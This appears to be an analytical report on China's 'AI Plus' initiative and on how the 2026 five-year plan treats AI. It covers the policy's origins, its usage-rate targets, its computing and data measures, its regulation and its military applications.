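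In the Chinese text printed by the technology news site Laoyaoba (2024), the promise takes up one clause. The slogan (人工智能+) comes in the middle of a sentence, between research on big data and AI and the building of digital industry clusters. The paragraph is about the digital economy and goes on to smart cities and digital villages. It has no list of fields, no target and no explanation of the plus sign, which Chinese officials already knew from an earlier slogan.

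### Internet Plus, the model for the slogan

In March 2015 Li Keqiang, then premier, announced an "Internet Plus" (互联网+) action plan in that year's work report. The slogan names a technology but not its use, so any ministry or industry can apply it to its own field, such as farming, logistics or finance. In July 2015 the State Council issued guiding opinions that applied the slogan to eleven fields and set goals for 2018 and 2025. The eleventh field was AI, which the internet was supposed to improve. By 2024 AI had taken the internet's place in the slogan, which became "AI Plus".

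Officials modeled both the name and the rollout of AI Plus on Internet Plus. Each time, the premier announced the slogan in March and the State Council later issued detailed opinions. The opinions came four months later for Internet Plus and seventeen months later for AI Plus. Chinese AI models improved a great deal in those seventeen months, so officials may have wanted to see what the models could do before writing instructions, but this is a guess.

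Four documents developed AI Plus before the 2026 plan, each with a different verb for what the government would do with it:

| Document | Verb | New phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Work report, March 2024 | Launch (开展) | "AI Plus" |
| Work report, March 2025 | Continue to advance (持续推进) | Wide use of "large models" |
| State Council opinions, August 2025 | Implement in depth (深入实施) | A "new form" of intelligent economy and society |
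| Party recommendations, October 2025 | Implement fully (全面实施) | "Seize the commanding heights" of AI applications in industry |

In the 2025 work report, Li again put AI Plus in the paragraph on the digital economy but said more about it. The government would "support the wide use of large models" (支持大模型广泛应用), meaning systems like the one behind ChatGPT. It would also develop "new-generation intelligent terminals" (新一代智能终端), such as connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and robots. Five months later, the State Council used this second phrase in its main numerical target.

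Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the group that drafted the report, said the aim was to combine China's digital capabilities with its manufacturing strength and huge market, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* (2025). His argument is about using AI rather than inventing it, and it relies on advantages China already had.

### The August 2025 opinions

The State Council (2025) set out the full policy in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Opinions (意见) of this kind are instructions to ministries and provincial governments and have less force than a law. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the State Council approved the text on 31 July. It published the text on 26 August.

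The opening paragraph of the 2025 opinions calls for a "new form" (新形态) of intelligent economy and intelligent society. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) credits the 2026 work report with first proposing the new form of the intelligent economy. The State Council had used the phrase seven months earlier, though the 2026 report may have been the first work report to use it. Much of the idea dates back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which called for an intelligent economy and described it in almost the same terms, including cooperation between humans and machines. The 2021 plan left out most of this ambition, and the 2025 opinions revived it.

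The opinions cover six fields:

| Field | Main aims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Speed up discovery and its conversion into products | Large scientific models, shared datasets, new methods in the social sciences |
| Industry | Use AI from design to operation, and foster companies built around it | Industrial software, farm robots, AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
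| Consumption | Create new things for people to buy | AI phones, connected cars, wearable devices, companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | Change how people work, learn and receive care | Agents for jobs that lack workers, virtual teachers, help with diagnosis, care of the elderly |
| Governance | Improve public services, safety and environmental protection | Automated paperwork, checks on public tenders, disaster warnings, policing |
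| Global cooperation | Share AI and shape its international rules | Open-source technology, help for poorer countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

In the 2021 plan, the government mostly wanted AI research and products. The State Council's opinions on AI Plus also cover how teachers give lessons and how companies organise their staff. One passage on services describes a move from internet services to a new model "driven" by intelligence, which is about as close as the State Council comes to saying that AI Plus succeeds Internet Plus.

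Eight supporting measures follow, including ones on models, data and computing power. The State Council wants more basic research on models, more efficient training and operation, and better tests of what models can do. For data, it proposes copyright rules suited to AI, the lawful release of publicly funded content, and ways to pay data owners according to how much their data contributes. The measure on computing power covers AI chips and their software, very large computing clusters, and a national network to match supply with demand.

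To help companies build applications, the government would set up national bases for pilot projects, support firms that rent out models and agents as a service, and tolerate some failed trials. Universities could count students' contributions to open-source projects towards their degrees. Another measure promotes AI education at every level and encourages employers to offer shares and stock options to keep skilled staff. The seventh measure provides for public purchasing, "patient" long-term capital and work on AI legislation, and the eighth covers the safety and security of AI systems.

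Almost none of this comes with a number. The opinions do not include a budget or an amount of computing power to build, and only the general goals have dates:

- By 2027, AI should be deeply integrated with the six fields, its core industries should be growing quickly, and the usage rate of intelligent terminals, agents and similar products should exceed 70%.
- By 2030, the usage rate should exceed 90%, and the intelligent economy should be "a major growth pole".
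- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

The 2017 plan set targets in yuan for the size of the AI industry. The 2025 opinions replace them with a target for how widely people use certain products, which suits a policy about applying AI. Under the opinions, the NDRC is to coordinate the policy and local governments are to adapt it to their own conditions.

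Ministries acted before the five-year plan. The industry ministry (MIIT) wrote the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) with seven other agencies. The document is dated 25 December 2025, and the ministry published it in January 2026, two months before the legislature received the draft of the 2026 plan.

### What the 90 per cent goal measures

The South China Morning Post's article, as reprinted in The Star, describes the AI Plus target for 2030 as bringing AI into 90% of the Chinese economy. The State Council's opinions contain no such target. Their only 90% figure for 2030 is the usage rate (应用普及率) of 新一代智能终端、智能体等, or "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and the like". The goals for 2027 and 2030 use the same Chinese term for this rate, but Georgetown University's English translation obscures this by using "penetration rate" for 2027 and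 "adoption rate" for 2030.

Other official sources support this reading. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the State Council carries on its English website, describes a penetration rate for terminals and agents. The Chongqing city government also set its goals as usage rates for these products in its December 2025 action plan and July 2026 AI plan.

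One version of the target, a usage rate, measures how common certain products are. The other, a share of the economy, would measure how much of the country's output involves AI, or how many of its businesses do. Someone who buys a phone with an AI assistant could raise the usage rate even if nobody at their workplace uses AI, while a steelworks that controls its furnaces with AI would count towards the share of the economy but might not raise the usage rate.

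The available figures for businesses are much lower than 90%. According to Xinhua's Korean-language report *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (August 2026), just over 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI. If the Post's reading is right, China would have about four years to raise adoption from that level to 90% across the whole economy, including small shops and farms.

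The real target may be much easier to reach, depending on how its terms are defined. The opinions do not specify whether the 90% refers to people, households, companies or devices, and the phrase "and the like" leaves the list of products open. If most new phones count as intelligent terminals, ordinary replacement of old phones could produce much of the required increase.

The Post probably combined the usage rate with the State Council's promise of "broad and deep integration" of AI with the six fields, which did not include a percentage. The article also implies that the target dates from 2024, but Li announced only the name that year. A high usage rate would not show that AI had made the economy more productive. MERICS, a German research institute on China, suggests output per worker in each industry as a better measure of success.

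### The Party recommendations of October 2025

AI Plus entered the Party recommendations for the 2026 plan two months after the State Council published the opinions. The recommendations adopted by the CCP Central Committee (2025) mention AI eight times, up from twice in the 2020 recommendations.

Six of the eight mentions are in item 14, on building a Digital China. Three of the item's six sentences, and about three fifths of its characters, are about AI. The rest cover data, the industrial internet and online platforms.

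The new wording in item 14 is more competitive than the State Council's. The Party wants to "seize the commanding heights" in applying AI to industry (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点), and to use AI to lead a change in how scientists do research. Item 14 also lists industry, culture, living standards and social governance as areas to combine with AI. Culture was only a small part of the August opinions. Consumption, one of the six fields in those opinions, is missing from the list, as are the 70% and 90% goals. The remaining two mentions of AI concern national security in emerging fields and cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

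The Party's 2020 recommendations had already called for integrating "the internet, big data, artificial intelligence and so on" with every industry, but the 2021 plan omitted that sentence. By 2025 the wording no longer included the internet and big data, and AI had its own national programme, AI Plus, which the 2026 plan then gave a chapter.

### Why the policy changed

Officials have stated some of their reasons for AI Plus, but analysts have inferred others from the timing and content of the documents.

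Economic growth is the best documented motive. The State Council wanted AI to become a major source of growth by 2030, and NDRC officials repeated the aim in November 2026, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). The October recommendations acknowledge weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a difficult shift from old to new sources of growth. In his 2025 report, Li said the economy grew 5% in 2024, which is fast for a large economy but well below China's earlier rates. He also said consumer prices rose only 0.2%, a common sign of weak demand.

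Officials hope that AI will let the same workers and machines produce more. State-owned China Daily described the August opinions as a response to AI's growing effect on productivity. But greater productivity does not by itself give households more money to spend, and China's immediate problem was weak demand. That may be why the State Council made consumption one of its six fields. Pei considers the Party's failure to revive the wider economy a greater weakness than China's dependence on Western technology.

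The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance* compares AI Plus with the industrial policy that made China a leader in electric cars. It also cites a forecast by NDRC head Zheng Shanjie that AI-related industries will be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The 2017 plan set the same figure for 2030, although the two may define AI-related industries differently. Hopes that AI would drive growth therefore predate AI Plus and cannot explain why the government acted on them so much more forcefully after 2023.

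Generative AI is a better explanation for the timing. A model that can write, program and answer questions is useful in far more jobs than one that recognises faces, so a policy for every industry became easier to justify. The official texts don't name ChatGPT as a cause, but much of their content depends on the technology it made popular. Li's 2025 report promotes large models, and the August opinions cover AI agents, synthetic training data and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. *Promoting the Effective Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes the link more directly by introducing the policy with the rapid progress of large models and their spread into new areas.

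The role of American export controls is partly documented. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it later tightened the rules several times. Triolo points out in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials drafted the 2021 plan before these controls, and he thinks the 2026 plan focuses much more on removing bottlenecks. The October recommendations call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and five other fields, and for a stronger struggle against foreign sanctions. They also omit a stock phrase calling peace and development the theme of the era, which Pei found in all the earlier recommendations. But AI is not one of the six fields, and neither the recommendations nor the August opinions give export controls as a reason for AI Plus.

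Analysts fill this gap in different ways. Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China’s Five-Year Plan* (2025) links the leadership's stronger wish for technological independence to rivalry with the United States. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that the controls are pushing officials to get more out of the chips China already has. One way is to move organisations onto large public clouds, which use chips more efficiently than small private data centres. She cites an estimate that cloud utilisation is about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States, and attributes the difference to state-owned firms and government agencies that have kept using their own data centres.

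This explains the measures on chips and computing networks well, but the slogan less well. A country with few advanced chips has a reason to focus on applying AI instead of racing to train the largest models. However, running AI in every school, factory and government office also takes many chips, so a shortage makes AI Plus both more attractive and harder to carry out.

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and that anyone could download and adapt for free. China Policy lists DeepSeek's success as part of the background to the 2025 work report, along with the robots that danced at that year's Spring Festival television gala. Li had announced AI Plus ten months before the release, so R1 cannot have inspired the slogan. But it may have given officials more confidence to expand the policy, because a strong Chinese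 model that any hospital or factory could run made widespread use look affordable.

The August opinions include a measure devoted to open-source AI. This fits that account but doesn't prove it, since the 2021 plan already promoted open-source software and the opinions don't mention DeepSeek. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues that when chips are scarce, a firm can sensibly give its models away and compete on efficiency, and that this also happens to serve the state's goals. Officials may therefore have adopted a strategy that companies had already found for themselves.

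The evidence on the ageing workforce is the weakest. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and the October recommendations list demographic change among the country's problems, but they do not present AI as a remedy. The closest official link is in the August opinions, where the State Council proposes AI agents for jobs that lack workers and AI help in caring for the elderly. The paragraph that proposes the agents also calls for steps to soften AI's impact on employment. Because the government expected some workers to struggle to find jobs even as other jobs went unfilled, ageing alone cannot explain a policy of using AI everywhere.

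## What the 2026 plan says about building and using AI

The 2026 plan divides AI policy into supply and use. Chapter 12 covers the computing power, algorithms and data that AI developers need. Chapter 13 covers the application of AI in factories, schools, clinics and government offices. Neither chapter contains a quantity or a deadline. The plan leaves out the State Council's goal of a 90% usage rate for intelligent terminals and agents by 2030, the main numerical target of AI Plus.

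Without numbers, the verbs are the best guide to what the government has promised. The plan doesn't define them, but their ordinary meanings suggest a rough order of strength:

| Verb | What it promises | Measures on supply |
|---|---|---|
| Build, establish (建设, 建立) | A result | Data centre clusters at national hubs; text collections and datasets for AI; rules on training data; a system for testing models |
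| Promote, advance, strengthen (推动, 推进, 加强) | More of an activity | Siting data centres with green electricity; national scheduling of computing; better model designs |
| Support, encourage (支持, 鼓励) | Help for others who act | Government purchase and leasing of computing; local computing for tasks that cannot wait; agents and embodied AI |
| Explore, study (探索, 论证) | An inquiry | Very large computing clusters; paths to 通用人工智能 |

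A strong verb doesn't make a measure binding. Chapter 62 requires officials only to create favourable conditions for industrial development, which is the subject of most of Chapter 12. Drafters also vary their verbs for style, so they probably use "promote" and "advance" interchangeably, but they probably mean quite different things by "build" and "explore".

### Computing power

AI developers use computing power (算力) in two stages. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data, which can require thousands of chips running for weeks. In inference, the finished model answers questions or controls a machine. Each use takes far less computing than training, but the total becomes very large when millions of people use the model. Both stages run best on specialised chips, and American export controls limit China's access to the best ones.

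Chapter 12's section on computing power never uses the term 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), so it adds nothing to the count of 52. In the final Chinese text, the section instead uses 智算 ("intelligent computing") three times for the kind of computing that AI needs.

The most definite promise is to speed up the building of data centre clusters at national hubs. The hubs belong to East Data, West Computing (东数西算), a programme to process data from the crowded east of the country in western regions with more land and cheaper electricity. Chapter 7, on infrastructure, extends the programme by promising a "national integrated computing network" (全国一体化算力网). According to Box 7 of the draft, this involves new data centres of several kinds, a platform to monitor and schedule their work, and common standards for pooling and connecting them.

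In principle, the network would work much like a power grid. Data centres would report their spare capacity to the platform, which would send each customer's job to a centre with idle chips. The plan uses the power industry's word for connecting a plant to the grid (并网).

Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, attributes China's idle chips during a shortage to local governments, which raced to build data centres to meet digitalization targets. They often didn't check whether the area had enough electricity, enough customers or equipment suitable for AI. These centres compete for scarce AI chips with the small data centres that state-owned firms and government agencies run for themselves. Schaefer reads the plan's call for "orderly construction" as the central government taking back control over where new centres go. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up the development of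 advanced chips, but can do a lot to reduce waste.

The plan's wording supports this account. Chapter 12 allows other regions to add computing power only "moderately" (适度), for tasks that need a very fast response, such as controlling factory machines. Chapter 7 calls for infrastructure to be built moderately, but not excessively, ahead of demand. However, that rule also applies to railways, power lines and reservoirs, and Chapter 16 warns against premature and inefficient public investment in general. The caution about data centres may therefore stem as much from local government debt as from American export controls.

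Scheduling also has technical limits. Chips training a large model exchange data constantly, so they usually have to be in one place or in a few places with very fast connections. Idle chips in dozens of small towns are poorly suited to this work. Chips from different makers also need different software. The network is likely to help more with inference and with smaller jobs that can wait for a free slot.

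Very large clusters would solve this problem, but the government promises only to study (论证) whether to build any. The verb refers to the expert assessment that comes before a decision on a major project. In Box 6, the plan also uses it for the western route of the South–North Water Diversion, a canal and tunnel scheme that Chinese engineers have discussed for decades. The plan doesn't explain the hesitation, but one possible reason is that the government doesn't yet know whether it can get enough advanced chips to fill the clusters.

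The government also supports leasing computing power and the purchase of computing services by public bodies. An agency would pay for computing time as needed, as it does for electricity, and would no longer need its own data centre. Leasing would let a small company use chips it cannot afford to buy, and the section ends with a promise to lower computing costs for such companies. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina forum, connects these purchases with the plan's aims of bringing hardware and software under Chinese control and increasing government purchases of Chinese innovations. He argues that together they give officials authority for a system of purchasing and subsidies in which a firm's cheapest choice is to follow the state's aims.

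The promise to site computing together with green electricity addresses another constraint, power supply. Data centres run day and night and use a great deal of power, while China's largest wind and solar bases are mostly far from its largest cities. A data centre near a solar base needs less long-distance transmission, but it is less suitable for tasks that need an instant answer because it is far from users. Chapter 47, on carbon emissions, adds a promise to make computing facilities more energy-efficient.

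Finally, the government wants an "ecosystem" of hardware and software that China controls. Developers have little use for a chip that can't run their programs, and many AI developers write for the software of Nvidia, the leading American chip company. Box 8 therefore pairs high-performance AI chips with the basic software to run them. Box 3 calls for more capacity to manufacture advanced chips and for newer techniques, such as stacking circuits in three dimensions and doing calculations inside the memory. These techniques could recover some of the performance China loses because it lacks the best manufacturing equipment. Paul Triolo concludes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing is no longer thinking only of catching up at one stage of chip manufacturing.

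The entry on computing in Box 7 has no figure for chips, data centres or total capacity, which is unusual for the plan's infrastructure policy. Another entry in the box sets targets of 500,000 base stations for an improved version of 5G and one million ports for very fast fibre connections. The supply of chips may be too uncertain for a public target, or the government may have a target that it prefers not to publish.

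### Algorithms and models

In the second section of Chapter 12, the government calls for faster breakthroughs in AI theory, better model architectures, and more efficient training and inference. An architecture is the basic design of a model, including how its layers connect and which parts work on a given input. A better design can reach the same result with fewer calculations, so this research would also ease the chip shortage.

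The government also wants closer coordination of models, chips, cloud services and applications, which the plan shortens to 模芯云用. Different companies often develop these separately, so they may not work well together. If chip designers know which calculations the newest models use most, they can build chips that do them quickly. Model developers can in turn adapt their designs to chips that Chinese factories can make. Some developers had started doing this before the plan was final. Sun notes in the DigiChina forum that Zhipu AI, a Beijing model developer, had already adapted its models to chips from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and Cambricon.

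For newer kinds of AI the verb is weaker. The government "encourages" innovation in four of them:

- multimodal models, which handle text, images and sound together;
- agents;
- embodied AI;
- swarm intelligence, in which many machines or programs coordinate with one another, as in a formation of drones.

Embodied AI gets firmer treatment in Box 3, where it has its own entry among the new industries. The others have no such entry, so the plan may do little more than "encourage" them.

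Chapter 12 also promotes both general-purpose large models and industry-specific ones. A general model can write, program and answer questions on most subjects, but it is expensive to train and may contain little information about the faults of a particular type of turbine. An industry model covers less and can be smaller and cheaper. The government wants developers to improve both kinds by using them in "high-value" settings, where mistakes and missing abilities soon become obvious. It also promises a system for evaluating what models can do, which would help a hospital or factory choose between suppliers whose claims are hard to compare.

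The plan does not settle whether companies should publish their models. Chapter 13 calls for progress on open-source development, and Box 10 calls for technology and communities open to the whole world. But as Martin Chorzempa points out in the DigiChina forum, nothing in the plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from keeping its future models closed.

### The wording on general AI

The most disputed phrase in Chapter 12 is a promise to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能. 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence".

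In the DigiChina forum, Triolo translates the term as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI". She argues that the Chinese term describes a tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise humanlike intelligence. EUCLERA's translation uses "general AI", which avoids the choice, but it also says China is "actively exploring" the paths, adding an "actively" that is not in the Chinese. The choice matters because a tool that many industries can use is an ordinary aim of industrial policy, while a machine that could do most human mental work would be a far more radical one.

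The surrounding text supports translating 通用人工智能 as "AGI". The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型), which were already in wide use when officials wrote the plan. If 通用人工智能 meant only AI with many uses, there would be no need to explore paths to it. Chinese researchers also commonly use the term to translate AGI. Costigan is right that 通用 does not itself refer to human intelligence, but the English word "general" in AGI doesn't either.

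The verb "explore" probably matters more for policy than the translation, because the government does not promise to build AGI or reach it by a certain year. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, and she infers that officials regard it as a longer-term goal. On her reading, researchers and companies may pursue AGI as long as it doesn't become China's only approach to AI. Almost all of the rest of Chapter 12 concerns models and equipment that people can use now, which fits this interpretation well.

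Under the brain science programme in Box 8 of the draft, the government would "build" (构建) a brain-inspired general intelligence system. "Build" is a much firmer verb than "explore", but the entry appears alongside research on brain function and brain disease, so it may refer to an experimental laboratory system. Even so, the sentence in Chapter 12 alone understates the official interest in general intelligence.

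### Data

The third section of Chapter 12 covers data and uses the firmest wording in the chapter. The government promises to build AI corpora, which are large collections of text or speech used to train language models, and high-quality datasets for fields including energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance.

These datasets give models information that is scarce on public websites, such as how a particular blast furnace behaves before it fails. Companies and agencies hold this information, often in incompatible formats, and have little reason to share it. The plan's remedies include common standards, a single national register of data resources, wider access to government data, and "trusted data spaces", shared systems in which a company can let others analyse its data under agreed rules without giving up control of it. Box 7 adds bases for data labelling, the work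 of marking up examples for a model, such as outlining tumours in medical scans.

Much of this predates the current interest in AI. In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa describes a national data market as a longstanding ambition that has become more important because data can now be used to train models.

The last promise on AI in this section is a system for the 合理使用 of training data. EUCLERA translates this as "responsible use", which sounds like a restriction on developers. Triolo's "reasonable use" is closer to the Chinese. But Chinese lawyers also use 合理使用 to mean fair use, the legally permitted use of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. If the plan uses the term in that sense, the government may be planning an exception that would help developers. The plan doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. The State Council's opinions of August 2025 called for both copyright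 rules suited to AI and payments to data owners, so the eventual system could easily contain some of each.

### Factories, schools, clinics and offices

Chapter 13 opens with a promise to implement AI Plus "fully". Its list of areas to combine with AI follows the Party recommendations of October 2025, while Box 10 follows the six fields in the State Council's opinions. As a result, consumption has its own entry in the box but is missing from the list. Culture is on the list, but the box includes it only as part of the entry on people's well-being.

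| Verb | Measures on use |
|---|---|
| Build | National bases for testing AI applications; centres where the public can try AI products |
| Promote, expand, strengthen | AI in industrial design, production and operations; new ways of teaching; diagnostic aids in local clinics; large models in government offices; AI in policing and disaster relief |
| Explore | AI-driven methods of research; more equal access to education and basic health care; public services that anticipate what people need |

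The plan uses its firmest verbs for things the state can build itself. A ministry can open a test base, but it cannot make AI useful to a furniture factory, so most measures on using AI only promise to promote something. The plan is therefore more definite about supplying AI than about using it, even though AI Plus is a policy about use.

**Manufacturing.** The test bases are for pilot-scale testing (中试), the stage between the laboratory and regular production. An inspection system that finds scratches on sample parts may fail on a production line with poor light and vibration, and a small manufacturer can't afford to stop its line to find out. Developers could discover such problems at a shared base first. Box 10 extends AI to every stage of industry, from design to operation. One of its examples is forecasting the output of wind and solar plants, which helps grid operators decide how much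 other power they need. The farming examples are breeding, farm management and disease control, and the service examples include agents for software, finance and logistics.

The main sentence on manufacturing in Chapter 13 does not mention AI. Its slogan, 智改数转网联, combines intelligent upgrading, digital transformation and network connections. A factory that still keeps its records on paper needs the digital transformation and network connections before the intelligent upgrading. The government also wants to cultivate "intelligent-native" (智能原生) businesses, meaning businesses designed around AI from the start.

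**Education.** Chapter 13 calls for using AI to help change how schools teach. Box 10 mentions AI learning companions, AI teachers and lessons that adapt to each pupil. The wording on making education more equal is weaker, as the government will only "explore" how technology can help. This caution seems sensible, because an AI tutor could give a village pupil help that the local school lacks, but could also widen the gap if richer schools use it better.

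Chapter 13 calls for the "orderly" introduction of "digital-intelligent technology" in medicine, including for help with diagnosis, health management, insurance services and care for elderly and disabled people. The same sentence uses "artificial intelligence" for teaching, so a count of 人工智能 leaves out the medical uses. Box 10 gives priority to clinics that provide basic care, where doctors have less specialist training and a second opinion from a machine may be most useful. It also promotes AI health assistants for the public. Box 9 of the 2021 plan already included software that helps doctors with diagnosis, under the heading of digital applications, so the newer part is the emphasis on small clinics and patients.

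Under Chapter 62, officials are to divide up and assign tasks in public services, so AI in schools and clinics may come under closer supervision than AI in factories. But the plan gives no figure for the number of clinics or pupils, so an inspector would have little to measure.

The strongest caution in Chapter 13 concerns large models in government work, which officials are to deploy "safely, prudently and in an orderly way" (安全稳妥有序). A model could harm someone by giving them a false pension rule, or it could leak confidential files. The government will also explore services that identify people's needs and arrange help before they apply, for instance by telling new parents about a benefit.

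The chapter's next sentence, on using AI for public security, has no such caution. The government wants to "deepen" this use to improve early warning, command decisions and response speed. Box 10 lists market inspections, workplace safety, disaster relief, public order, the policing of the internet and environmental protection. The plan also proposes exploring a security system in which people, "digital humans" and robots work together. Some of these uses, such as flood warnings, are uncontroversial, but others could greatly increase the state's ability to watch its citizens, and Chapter 13 sets no limits on them.

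**Science and consumption.** The first entry in Box 10 promotes large scientific models, which EUCLERA translates as "large language models in the scientific domain". The Chinese term (科学大模型) does not mention language, and such a model might learn from protein structures or weather records instead of text. The entry on consumption covers AI phones, computers and robots, as well as applications that save time or provide company.

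### Mentions outside Part Four

Twelve of the draft's 52 mentions of AI are outside Part Four. Three are in Box 8's entry on AI, and two concern employment. The other seven are scattered across the plan, and in most of them AI is one item in a list, as it usually was in the 2021 plan.

Chapter 8 lists AI first among the frontier sciences, ahead of quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. Chapter 11 uses stronger language, calling for universities to set up courses in AI, chips and other urgently needed fields in an "extraordinary" way (超常规), which probably means faster than the normal procedure for approving new degrees. Chapter 8 uses the same word for the measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips. Box 15 also calls for 200 bases where vocational colleges and companies jointly train students in AI, chips, the low-altitude economy and other priority industries. This is the only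 one of the 52 mentions of AI that comes with a number, and that number covers the other industries too.

Under Chapter 17, the government would use AI and big data to supervise public procurement. Governments, public institutions and state-owned companies would buy through shared platforms, and every stage of a project would be visible. Software could then search thousands of bids for warning signs, such as nearly identical documents from rival companies. The measure is part of a campaign against local protectionism, the practice of officials favouring companies from their own area. The measure's success depends on whether those officials act on the warnings.

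Three mentions concern other countries. Chapter 22 encourages AI companies and internet platforms to find uses for their products abroad. The same passage calls for stricter security reviews of Chinese investment overseas, so the government may both encourage and restrict the expansion of a company with sensitive technology. Chapter 23 lists AI, along with green development and the digital economy, among eight areas for more cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative. Box 10 promises to build a Belt and Road platform for cooperation on AI. Chapter 24 calls for China to propose international rules for AI and other new fields.

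### The armed forces

Part Fifteen, on defence, never uses the full term for AI, but it contains one of the plan's most ambitious uses of the technology. Chapter 55 commits China to building (构建) an "intelligentised military system" (智能化军事体系). Chinese military writers distinguish three kinds of forces: mechanised ones, which rely on engines and vehicles; "informatised" ones, which rely on sensors and networks; and "intelligentised" ones, which rely on AI. The plan calls for faster development of all three together, rather than completing one stage before starting the next.

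Chapter 55 also describes some of what the system would contain. The military would coordinate its information networks and make more use of its data, the same inputs that Chapter 12 calls for in civilian AI. It would also speed up work on unmanned intelligent forces and on ways to counter an enemy's. The chapter does not specify which decisions people would leave to machines.

Chapter 56 promises a "green channel", or fast track, for advanced civilian research to reach the armed forces. Box 3 lists swarm control under commercial spaceflight, next to "active defence" in space, and Chapter 12 encourages swarm intelligence, among other technologies. A company that develops software for groups of delivery drones could therefore find a military customer for it.

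Chapter 57 of the 2021 plan named AI among seven fields for cooperation between civilian and military institutions. The corresponding chapter of the 2026 plan refers only to "emerging fields". Mentions of AI in the defence part therefore fell from one to none, while the goal expanded from intelligent weapons to an intelligentised military system.

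## What the 2026 plan says about AI risks, rules and jobs

Few of the 52 mentions are about controlling AI, although the South China Morning Post's article on the draft plan opened with Beijing's emphasis on "safe and orderly" AI. Four are about rules for AI inside China and four are about international cooperation, all in Chapter 14. Three in other chapters are about jobs. Even these few mentions are a marked change from the 2021 plan, which had one ambiguous phrase on AI and security and did not connect AI with employment.

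"Orderly" has a weaker meaning in a Chinese plan than in an English headline. The title of Chapter 14 calls for a "healthy and orderly" (健康有序) environment for digital development, and the plan sets the same goal for low-flying aircraft and international air freight.

### Which rules are new

Chapter 14's section on regulation is a single dense paragraph. The verbs in the plan's Chinese text are a fair guide to what already exists. Drafters usually write "improve" (完善, 健全) for a system that is already running, and "explore establishing" (探索建立) or "promote establishing" (推动建立) for one that is not.

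| Measure in Chapter 14 | Verb | What China had in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines | Improve | Rules for particular kinds of AI, but no general AI law |
| Algorithm filing | Improve | A registry since 2022 |
| Transparency management | Improve | Compulsory labels on AI-generated content since 2025 |
| Safety assessment | Improve | Checks on public generative AI services since 2023 |
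| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Improve | General procedures for cybersecurity incidents |
| Tiered management of technology uses | Build | No general system |
| Ownership of AI-generated works | Explore establishing | Court decisions in individual cases |
| Rights and duties of developers, operators and users | Explore establishing | Duties for service providers, but no general division of liability |
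| Risk management over a system's whole life | Promote establishing | Rules for some stages |

Since 2022, AI companies have had to file with the government's algorithm registry before offering a service to the public, according to the article in The Star. In the filing, they describe what an algorithm is for and roughly how it works, while a safety assessment tests what a model produces. In these assessments, 安全 (safety or security) also covers political content, because the 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". A promise to improve safety assessment could therefore lead to better tests for dangerous abilities, stricter censorship, or both.

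The labelling rules make companies mark AI-generated text, images and video. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that China was the first country to set such rules (*伦理协同规则*, 2026). The plan doesn't define "transparency management", which could go well beyond labels, for instance by making developers disclose what data they trained on.

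The provisions on ownership and liability deal with questions that Chinese law has not settled. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright in an AI-generated image to the person who had written the prompts, but that decision does not bind other courts. Liability is even harder to settle. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system that its supplier built on another company's free model, and the system misses a tumour, the hospital, the supplier and the model's developer can each blame the other two. Until a rule divides the responsibility, a cautious hospital may prefer not to use the system, so this part of Chapter 14 would help AI Plus as well as patients.

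Managing risk over an AI system's whole life could be the largest change. The 2023 rules cover generative AI offered to the public and exempt models that a company develops or uses only internally. Full life-cycle regulation would cover design, training data, testing, release, updates and retirement. It would therefore include development work that regulators now see little of.

The plan gives no criteria for the tiers in its tiered management of AI. Officials would presumably apply light rules to a translation app and strict ones to software that controls a power station. The European Union's AI Act works in a similar way.

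The paragraph ends with a promise to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. These are the only specific AI risks in the plan, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The paragraph does not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making weapons, or systems that people can no longer control.

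The plan does not promise a dedicated AI law. Chapter 14 mentions only improving "laws and regulations" in the field. Chapter 5 is more definite about other new industries and calls for legislation on intelligent driving, biomedicine and the low-altitude economy. It also proposes exploring "sandbox" regulation, in which companies try out new products under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. Chapter 58, on the legal system, gives priority to laws on finance and on bidding for contracts.

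### National security without AI

Part Fourteen, on national security, never mentions AI, although the Party recommendations of October 2025 named it among the emerging fields where China should build up its security capacity. Chapter 51 keeps the phrase "emerging fields" but drops the list. The part's major projects, listed in Box 23, cover grain, oil and gas, coal, minerals, emergency supplies and disaster forecasting. Chapter 53 calls for strict regulation of biotechnology research and applications but has no similar provision for AI.

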